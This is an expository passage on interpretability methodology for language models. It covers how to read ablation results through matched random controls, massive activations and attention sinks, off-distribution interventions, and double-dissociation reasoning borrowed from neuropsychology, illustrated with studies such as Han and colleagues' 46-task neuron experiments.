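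Real steps are rarely independent. If the ablated model failed at every step of one problem in ten and made no mistakes on the rest, it would score 90% however long the problems were. Models also sometimes notice and correct a wrong step, so accuracy can drop less than the formula predicts. But the formula is still a useful baseline. An experimenter can measure how often the ablated model gets a single step right when given correct earlier steps, and use this to predict its score on whole problems. If the measured score is far below the prediction, uniform damage to each step probably doesn't explain the whole effect of the ablation.

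Difficulty can have a similar effect within a single forward pass. Suppose an ablation adds random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to the right answer's lead over its closest rival. The model then switches to the wrong answer about 0.1% of the time if the lead was 3, and about 31% of the time if it was 0.5. So the same damage can sharply lower accuracy on a hard task while leaving it near 100% on an easy control task.

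### Suppressing high-norm activations

The control condition of one recent experiment shows this pattern in real models. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose that the norm (length) of an activation vector indicates how intensively a model is reasoning. To test this, they multiplied high-norm activations by 0.1 in the last quarter of each model's layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal proportion of randomly chosen activations.

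Even random suppression can look like a specific loss of advanced mathematics. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, suppressing a random 5% of activations lowered accuracy on AIME competition problems from 36.7% to 8.3%, but only from 88.3% to 85.9% on GSM8K and from 59.3% to 57.5% on MMLU-Pro. AIME problems are harder and usually need much longer solutions, so narrow margins and accumulated errors could both have contributed to the larger drop.

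The percentages apply to each layer separately, so choosing a random 1% of tokens in each of the last ten of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers affects about 10% of tokens at least once. The table gives this model's accuracy.

| Suppressed activations | AIME | GSM8K | BBH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 96.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Random, 1% | 43.3% | 90.3% | 75.4% | 46.8% | 60.2% |
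| High-norm, 1% | 30.1% | 86.1% | 52.8% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Random, 5% | 23.3% | 61.3% | 47.8% | 5.6% | 41.7% |

Suppressing 1% of activations is clearly more harmful when they are high-norm than when they are random. Zhang and colleagues take this gap between the two 1% rows as strong causal evidence that reasoning is concentrated in high-norm activations. But on every benchmark in the table, and on a sixth that modifies GSM8K, the high-norm score lies between the scores for random suppression at 1% and at 5%. More general damage would therefore produce the same result. The GPQA score of 11.4% is also far below chance, so many answers were probably unusable.

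In one example from the study that fits this reading, the model had to work out how much money three friends shared. Random suppression of 271 out of 2,048 tokens filled the solution with stray characters and words from other languages, but the model still reached the correct total. High-norm suppression of only 91 tokens reduced the text to fragments and repeated symbols, so the model had lost the ability to write coherent text as well as the ability to reason.

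The control matches how many activations were suppressed but not how far they moved. Multiplying by 0.1 moves an activation of length 500 by 450, and one of length 200 by only 180. How much this matters is hard to say, because the models rescale activations before using them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for this normalisation, leaving out a learned scale that the next layer's weights can absorb:

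√d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Shrinking an activation leaves its direction unchanged, so the next attention or MLP block receives the same normalised vector as before. The harm comes when the block adds its output to a stream that is a tenth of its former size, because that output is now about ten times as large relative to everything earlier layers added.

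The study's descriptions of the intervention are also inconsistent. In an appendix, the researchers first write that they suppressed the hidden-state dimensions with the largest norms and compared this with suppressing the same number of random dimensions. They then describe choosing tokens and suppressing their activations. The second description is more likely to be right, since the formula in the main text scales the whole vector and the example gives a number of tokens. Suppressing a few large dimensions at every token would test a claim about directions, while suppressing whole activations at chosen tokens tests a claim about positions in the text.

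Some of the reported scores also look wrong. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models have the same high-norm MMLU-Pro scores, to two decimal places, at three of the four suppression levels. Several scores in the random rows for Qwen3-32B appear to be in the wrong columns. The broad pattern also appears in the Llama models, so it probably doesn't depend on these entries.

### A few very large coordinates

Normalisation also explains how removing a single number can severely damage a model. For example, the activation (2000, 1, 2, 2) has a length of almost exactly 2,000, so the formula turns it into roughly (2, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002). Setting the first coordinate to zero reduces the length to 3, and the result becomes (0, 0.67, 1.33, 1.33). The other three coordinates are unchanged in the stream, but the next block receives them about 670 times larger. Setting the first coordinate to an average value such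 as 1,950 instead would change almost nothing.

Language models do contain coordinates like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them massive activations, using "activation" for a single number instead of a whole vector. The paper loosely defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output for a short text met this definition. The largest was above 2,000, while the median was about 0.2.

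Setting those four values to zero at one layer destroyed the model's ability to predict text and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The model depends on the large values, but they hardly vary between texts, so Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as constant bias terms.

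These constants affect attention. The large values often appear at the first token and some punctuation marks, and later attention heads direct much of their attention to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. In LLaMA3-8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what the first layer's MLP writes to the first token, and the sinks failed to form at any depth. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a model trained under a different design can predict text just as well without either the large values or the sinks. A network's dependence on them comes from how it was built and trained, so a collapse after removal is weak evidence about what language modelling or reasoning requires in general.

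Single weights can matter as much as single coordinates. In 2025, Yu and colleagues reported "super weights", individual parameters whose removal makes text prediction worse by orders of magnitude, and traced the large coordinates back to them. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, replicated the finding in five models. In OLMo-7B, the removal raised perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect.

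A large coordinate isn't always important either. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) zeroed massive activations in many more models. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the activations with their averages instead of zeros left perplexity unchanged in all four. The team found no reliable way to predict when zeroing would be harmful.

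Substituting an average can still do damage, though. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two models of a newer design, replacing the large coordinates with averages also lowered accuracy on commonsense questions and worsened text prediction. Deleting four random coordinates had little effect.

### Why variance is a poor guide

The coordinate of Qwen3-8B that accounts for 99.98% of the mean-centred variance from layer 6 onward belongs to this family. Kean and Boix-Adsera identify it as number 2276 of 4,096 and report a second coordinate, number 233, that is 830 times the median size. Both are largest at attention-sink positions. The first token makes up 1.2% of positions but contributes 56% of the two coordinates' squared magnitude.

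Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the large values in the same model to the 14th of its 72 blocks. This is the MLP of the seventh layer, or layer 6 counting from zero, so the two studies seem to agree. The values stay in the stream until two blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

Variance measures how far values typically lie from their mean. A coordinate that is enormous at the first token and ordinary elsewhere will have a huge variance even if it follows the same pattern in every prompt. Its variance then mostly reflects token position and is almost unrelated to the problem the model has to solve, while a direction with a millionth of the variance could distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one.

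How much the coordinate matters may also depend on depth. At layers 6 through 14, the search for a subspace that preserves logic initially stalled at a loss of about 0.69. This is ln 2, the loss expected if the edited model gives two answers equal probability while the intact model puts all its probability on one of them. When Kean and Boix-Adsera forced the subspace at layer 6 to include two chosen coordinates, the loss dropped from about 0.67 to 0.0034. But the successful late-layer subspaces mostly exclude these coordinates. A plausible reason is that an edit at layer 6 disturbs the attention sink for nearly 30 more layers, whereas only 13 layers remain after layer 22.

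Kean and Boix-Adsera attribute the stall to the optimiser, so the stall doesn't prove that layer 6 depends on the coordinates. Their method also replaces what lies outside the subspace with an average, so its success in late layers doesn't show that the model would still work with the coordinate set to zero there.

### Activations the later layers have never received

An edited activation can be abnormal even if every coordinate has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including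 replacement with parts of other activations and reconstruction by an SAE, shifted activations away from the natural distribution.

Some of these shifts do no harm. If the network multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, then adding a change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Other shifts may activate parts of the network that natural text never activates. The output then shows how the model responds to an input that natural text cannot produce, which may have little to do with how it normally reaches an answer.

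Harmful shifts are difficult to tell from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by adding artificial pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts unless an intervention triggered them, so normal behaviour was unchanged. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify the interventions that had produced the expected answer only because of these pathways.

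Experimenters can check for this problem by measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. On prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the misleading interventions. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions, if anything, produced activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did. Showing that ablated activations look normal at the edited layer therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

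Liu and Chen had more success by forcing every later neuron back into the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measuring how much of the answer's lead disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the artificial pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

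In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. About 30% did in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen deliberately kept the intervention away from the direction the model uses.

These experiments looked at interventions that change an answer in an expected way, but ablation has a related problem. A model may fail after an ablation because it lacks information or because the edit caused abnormal activity in later layers. The same test could be adapted to tell these causes apart. If returning the later neurons to their normal ranges restored accuracy, abnormal activity would be the more likely cause.

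### Random subspaces of equal rank

The most common control removes a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one under study. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a comparison like this is necessary because features share directions, so removing any subspace destroys some information. If removing random subspaces of the same size does no harm, the number of dimensions removed can't by itself explain the damage from removing the chosen one.

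Removing random subspaces can reduce performance, and the size of the drop depends on the task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small models on two tasks, parity (whether a count is odd or even) and matching two kinds of brackets. In Mamba-130M, removing random subspaces of about 256 dimensions out of 768 reduced performance by 1.3% on parity and 10.3% on brackets. In Pythia-160M, the drops were 2.4% and 41.8%, though the subspaces removed for parity were often smaller. Someone who compared only the two Pythia scores might have mistaken these random directions for a bracket-matching subspace.

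Removing two subspaces of equal rank can change an activation by different amounts. On average, a random subspace of rank k in a stream with d dimensions contains k/d of an activation's squared length, or about 0.05% for two dimensions out of 4,096. Researchers usually choose the target subspace because something in it stands out, so it tends to contain much more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured the difference for a direction learned from human ratings of texts. The learned direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations, while random directions held between 0.049% and 0.259% on average, so removing the learned direction took away at least six times as much variance.

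The study also used the same method to learn a direction from shuffled ratings. Removing that direction left the ratings about as easy to predict as before. A control with shuffled labels repeats the whole procedure for finding a direction, so it tests whether the procedure would have found a damaging direction even without a real pattern in the data.

Adding a direction avoids the mismatch in size that arises with ablation, because the distance moved does not depend on how much of the direction was already there. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) changed how often models decline to answer by adding a multiple of a learned direction. Adding the same multiple of a random direction moved the activation exactly as far but had no clear systematic effect, although the control used only a single run.

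A random control that changes nothing is also uninformative, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked that its random control affected the output. Removing a learned direction at all 80 layers of a model reduced the number of responses with an unwanted pattern from 21 to 9 out of 50. Removing a random direction left 19, although it changed the wording of 42 responses. The random edit probably still removed less than the learned one, because giving both directions the same length doesn't mean the activations contain equal amounts of each.

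### Matching the size of the change

A stricter control ablates a different part of the activation that is about the same size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one for SAE features. It measures the length of the vector that the selected features contribute to the residual stream, then collects other active features in random order until their combined contribution is nearly as long, and ablates those instead. Both ablations remove about the same amount, so any remaining difference in accuracy must come from which features were removed.

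Controls like this can show that most of an effect is general damage. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied an experimental language model with some MLP units designed to perform logical operations. Removing all of these units increased the prediction loss by 5.16 nats. Removing an equal number of ordinary units increased it by 4.63 nats by the end of training, up from 1.11 earlier, because the network had come to depend on most of its parts. About 90% of the damage was therefore not specific to the logical units. Without the control, the 5.16-nat increase would have looked like strong evidence that the model needs them.

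In other cases the effect survives comparison with matched controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model explicitly corrects itself while researchers push its activations off course. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating other features with similar activation statistics gave a rate of 4.2% across three independent random sets. Both ablations affected the quality of the model's first attempt similarly, so general damage was about equal and only the self-correction rate differed. Using several random sets also shows how much results vary between draws. *DV-Lens* (2026) compared chosen weight columns with controls closely matched in size and found success rates of 30.82% and 3.13% respectively, but it used only one random draw per setting, so it couldn't measure this variation.

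Matching by variance needs care in a model like Qwen3-8B, where all coordinates other than number 2276 together account for only 0.02% of the total variance. A random direction captures 1/4,096 of the total on average, or about 0.024%, and almost all of that comes from a slight overlap with coordinate 2276. Two directions with equal variance could therefore differ greatly in how much information they carry about the prompt. A sensible control would exclude the large coordinates, or the sink positions, before matching.

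Another weakness of random directions is that the model may not use them for anything. An experimenter can instead remove the directions for an unrelated concept that is active on the same prompts. If this does little harm, then the damage from removing the target isn't just the damage from removing any direction the model uses. Experiments on the J-space (directions that dispose a model to say particular words) use random words for a similar purpose. The unrelated concept has to be active, because removing a direction for "violin" on a prompt about algebra would probably change very little, making it no better as a control than a random direction with almost no activation along it.

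When researchers can't exactly match the size of the two interventions, they can suppress both the target and the control at several strengths, then compare them at strengths that do equal harm to some ordinary task. If reasoning still falls further when the target is suppressed, a difference in overall strength is no longer a good explanation. Testing only one strength can't show this, and a very high strength is particularly uninformative because the model fails in both conditions. In the high-norm experiment, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 0% on AIME in both conditions at a suppression level of 10%.

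### Matching the tasks

Even a perfect control for the intervention leaves differences between the tasks. One remedy is to measure each loss as a share of what the model could lose, which Kean and Boix-Adsera calculate as:

(edited accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

On a multi-step deduction test where guessing gives 50%, Qwen3-8B scored 73.6% without intervention and Gemma-4-12B scored 98.9%. A five-point drop would be about 21% of Qwen's margin above guessing but only about 10% of Gemma's. On a pattern-completion test, Qwen scored 54%, so close to guessing that a rise or fall would mean little.

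This correction doesn't equalise margins. Two tasks can both start at 100% even if the model answers one with far more confidence, and accuracy on the other will fall first. A better comparison uses control questions with similar intact accuracy, similar answer lengths and, where possible, similar margins for the right answer. Researchers should also check that the reasoning questions need reasoning. Qwen scored 99.8% on an earlier version of the deduction test, but every false statement in that version mentioned a category absent from the premises, so the model could answer correctly just by looking for a familiar word.

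Researchers also check whether the ablated model can still predict ordinary text. Kean and Boix-Adsera compare the intact and edited models' next-token probabilities on a Wikipedia passage using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely. This comparison can reveal damage that multiple-choice questions miss, because a model can sometimes still rank four given answers after it has lost the ability to write. When Subramanian and colleagues removed super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

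Good text prediction doesn't rule out general damage, however, because each prediction starts from correct text, so errors can't build up. Suppose an ablation raises the risk of a fatal error from 0.01% to 0.1% per token. The average loss on a Wikipedia passage would barely change. In a solution of 2,000 tokens, again assuming independence, the chance of avoiding every such error would fall from 82% to 14%. Feeding the ablated model a correct solution token by token, as Dawes and colleagues did in their tree experiments, prevents errors from building up in reasoning text too. If the model then does much worse on tokens that require an inference than on equally uncertain tokens in ordinary text, accumulated errors can't be the reason.

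## Selective losses and double dissociations: do they reveal separate modules?

Matched controls can show that an ablation harms one ability more than others, but this selective loss can have several causes. If suppressing some neurons harms arithmetic and spares grammar, the model may have an arithmetic module, meaning a component that does arithmetic and little else. It may instead use one general system for both tasks, with arithmetic demanding more of it. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over whether selective losses in patients with brain damage reveal separate modules, and language model researchers have adopted their terms and some of their methods.

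### From single to double dissociations

A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, and two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT read regular words and made-up words perfectly but read only 47% of irregular words (words like "pint", whose pronunciation breaks the usual pattern). Patient WB read 90% of real words but failed on even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers explain this with two modules, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words. On this account, KT had lost the lookup module and WB had lost the rule module.

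A single dissociation may reflect only a difference in task difficulty. A double dissociation rules out the simplest form of that explanation. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource, and having more of it never lowers either score. If two patients differ only in how much of it they have left, the one with more must do at least as well as the other on both tasks. So if each patient outperforms the other on one task, they must differ in some other way.

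For a language model, let L(A, 1) be the accuracy lost on task 1 when an experimenter ablates part A. A double dissociation between parts A and B requires

L(A, 1) > L(B, 1) and L(B, 2) > L(A, 2)

Each inequality compares two ablations on the same task, so it doesn't matter if one task is harder.

Comparing the tasks within each patient is not enough to show separate modules. Suppose patient A has 70% of the resource left and scores 70% on task 1 and 95% on task 2, while patient B has 30% left and scores 30% and 5%. A does better on task 2 than on task 1, and B does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. But A scores higher than B on both tasks, so a single resource explains all four scores. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

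The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the classic account of these arguments in a 1988 book. According to Bullinaria, Shallice warned about resource artefacts and listed systems without modules that could produce double dissociations. One is a map in which neighbouring regions handle neighbouring inputs. In a map of the visual field, damage to one end would impair vision on the left and damage to the other would impair vision on the right, although both ends do the same kind of work. But at the time, Shallice knew of no evidence that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network, which spreads every task over the same units.

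### Double dissociations in a network without modules

In 1995 David Plaut published a neural network that seemed to supply this evidence. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how it worked. The network learned to turn written words into meanings, which were sets of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Feed-forward connections carried activity from spelling to meaning, while recurrent connections fed activity back into the network. Because concrete words had more features, they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly harmed abstract words, while lesions to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words. The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although someone using the usual reasoning would infer them from these results.

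Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is more about terminology than substance. Plaut's lesions damaged two pathways with different roles, so the double dissociation revealed a real division in the network. Naming the pathways after the words each lesion harmed would be a mistake.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater simulated lesions in fully distributed networks and found only single dissociations once the networks were large enough. (In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module.) Regular words survived damage better than irregular ones because words that follow the same pattern reinforce one another in training. But Bullinaria also describes how damage throughout a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. This happens because the common words are protected by their frequency and the rare ones by their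 regularity. An experimenter who ignored frequency could mistake the result for evidence of two systems.

Rare outcomes can also look like double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave the task 1 score more than 20 points above the task 2 score, and about 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who reported only one lesion of each kind would appear to have found a double dissociation.

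Psychologists have drawn different conclusions from such networks. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argue that patterns of damage can still constrain models without sharp boundaries between modules, and support this with two models of spelling. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure and would judge each case on its merits. On this view, even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, patients who read real words well but can't read made-up ones are a problem for some network models of reading, because damage to those models doesn't produce this pattern.

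### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesioning on a machine whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari video game system, down to its 3,510 transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385, about 11% of the total, kept only one or two of the games from starting.

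By the usual reasoning, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game. The games presumably use slightly different combinations of these functions when they start.

Jonas and Kording themselves offer the strongest qualifications. They tested whole games, each of which uses many functions at once, and they note that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They also accept that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not call this an understanding of the machine. Similarly, in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*,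 a parable from 2014, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card. This result is correct and useful, even though it doesn't explain how a video card works.

Lesions can therefore find real modules if the damage and the tests match the machine's actual divisions. Nobody knows these divisions in advance for a language model. Testing whether a result generalises is a partial check. The case for a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be stronger if removing it also stopped similar games and spared different ones. Jonas and Kording thought this unlikely. Han and colleagues included this kind of check in their experiments on language models.

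### Finding the neurons for 46 tasks

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain:

- **Language:** 8 tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.
- **Formal reasoning:** 20 tasks, of which 9 involve arithmetic, 4 logic, and 7 computer code or simple algorithms.
- **Physical reasoning:** 9 tasks, such as predicting whether an object will float.
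- **Social reasoning:** 9 tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They included a task for a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

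Testing every neuron separately would take far too long, so Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all neurons at once. Each neuron's score for a pair of prompts is

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the original answer's lead over the alternative answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, with a gradient of 0.2. Its score is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A second neuron that falls from 10 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.01 scores 0.09. The second neuron responds more strongly to the difference between the prompts but has less influence on the answer.

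They computed these scores at the last token before the answer, summed them over all of a task's examples, and selected the top 0.1% of neurons. The scores are estimates based on the assumption that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, so Han and colleagues checked them with direct interventions. They set the neurons selected for one task to their values from the alternative prompt while the model worked on a different task.

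For example, neurons selected on subtraction problems can be tested on computer code. One program multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3, which gives 19. The other multiplies by 3 instead of adding 3, which gives 48. The model reads the first program, but researchers set the subtraction neurons to the values they would have for the second. If accuracy falls, these neurons also carry something that matters for code. Han and colleagues did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks and report averages, so they didn't pick a few extreme lesions from many.

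### Losses within and across domains

Tasks in the same domain had an average neuron overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing a task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points. The pattern held in all six models. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

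The table gives their results for each domain. The last three columns show points of accuracy lost.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons replaced, own tasks | Own neurons replaced, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons replaced, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
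| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The test for a double dissociation compares the first and last columns of losses, which hold the tasks fixed and change only the neurons. Formal tasks lose 32.0 points when Han and colleagues replace formal neurons and 1.9 when they replace other neurons. Language tasks lose 20.4 points when they replace language neurons and 0.4 when they replace others. Unequal difficulty can't explain both results. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where neither comparison of losses was statistically significant.

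The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within domains. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are also close variants of one another. For instance, eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words, so it isn't surprising that they share neurons.

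Han and colleagues also illustrate these losses with a longer answer. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band, this time setting the top 5% of a domain's neurons to zero. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right without its language neurons, and wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions without its physical-reasoning neurons. The example is vivid, but it covers only one question.

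### Similar wording and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so they could share neurons for that reason alone. Han and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the four domains from the similarity of the prompts. Neuron overlap scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best measure of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39, and one based on shared words scored 0.12.

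They also found that tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The extra sharing was much smaller after accounting for sentence meaning (a standardised coefficient of 0.14) than after accounting for shared words (0.38), so similar content seems to explain part of the pattern.

As another check, Han and colleagues measured neuron overlap in GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. The last three scores are below chance because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, but the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, about half the smallest difference among the six main models (0.68). It nearly disappeared without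 the language tasks.

If the prompts alone had produced the pattern, GPT-2 should have shown it too, so Han and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest vocabulary-based explanation. But GPT-2 has no training in following instructions, and it failed to distinguish the prompts in most reasoning pairs. It may lack neurons for selecting the right kind of answer as well as neurons for reasoning. Han and colleagues also report no ablations in GPT-2, so the comparison covers only overlap.

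Answer format could plausibly explain some of the sharing of neurons between tasks. Han and colleagues selected neurons at the last token before the answer, mostly in the middle and late layers, where some neurons may just promote particular answers. Most arithmetic tasks and several code tasks have numerical answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case and a one-word label. The labels differ between tasks ("floats", "breaks", "melts"), so neurons for individual words can't explain all of the sharing, but neurons that copy the format of the examples might. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, and this could also help explain why physical reasoning overlaps more with other domains than language or formal reasoning does.

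A stronger test would use the same answer formats in every domain. Experimenters could write physical, social and logical questions with "yes" or "no" answers, then write the same questions with numbered options. If neurons selected in one format still affected only the domain they were selected for when tested in the other format, answer format could not explain the selectivity. The arithmetic tasks, written in symbols and in words, are a limited version of this test, and they do share neurons.

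### What the selection method can miss

Attribution patching can only find neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. A neuron with the same activation on both gets a score near zero, however much the model depends on it. In three of the four logic tasks, the alternative prompt changes "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" and leaves the premises alone, so the model has to make the same deduction both times. A neuron that helps with the deduction could therefore score near zero, while a neuron that responds to "right" or "wrong" could score highly.

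The choice of pairs affects other domains as well. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so many of the language neurons may deal with grammatical number. This would help explain why replacing them barely affected reasoning, since choosing between "is" and "are" isn't much help with a logic puzzle. The pairs don't test for neurons that help the model understand the question, which it must do to solve the puzzle.

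A general reasoning system that served all four domains could also go undetected if its activity didn't depend on which answer was right. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they would have missed any attention heads that several domains share. They show that the neurons that distinguish one answer from another differ by domain, which is compatible with the domains sharing a good deal of other machinery.

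The replacement method may also understate the cross-domain losses. If subtraction neurons have nearly the same activations on both versions of a grammar question, replacing one set of values with the other changes almost nothing. The small loss then shows that these neurons don't distinguish the two answers, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if they were missing.

Mean and zero ablation avoid this problem, and Han and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell shows the points lost on the domain's own tasks, then on other domains' tasks.

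| Neurons | Replacement | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

The losses remain selective under all three methods, but they are much smaller under mean and zero ablation. Scores on formal tasks fall by 32.9 points when the selected neurons are given misleading values, but only by 6 to 8 points when they are set to zero or to their mean values. Calling these neurons necessary for formal reasoning would be too strong, because the model can apparently answer most of the questions without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

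### Language units and mixed results for reasoning

An earlier study selected units with a method closer to brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted localizers, short tests that neuroscientists use to find a brain network by comparing its activity in two conditions. To find language units, they gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1% of units whose responses were most reliably stronger for the sentences. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units.

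AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated these units in ten models and found large effects. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with repetitions of "fool", but it still produced the usual ending when they ablated the same number of random units instead. Scores on tests of grammar and language understanding fell noticeably even when they ablated only the top 0.125% of units.

The results for reasoning varied between models. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic. Ablating the top 1% of units reduced performance on difficult mathematics questions more than ablating random units did in only three of ten models. To find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or signs. They found units specialised for theory of mind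 in four models.

Their results also don't include a double dissociation between language and reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails every task presented in words. But in the experiments by Han and colleagues, losing language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The results probably differ because the studies define language differently. Comparing sentences against made-up words picks out anything involved in processing meaningful text, while comparing "key" with "keys" picks out something much narrower.

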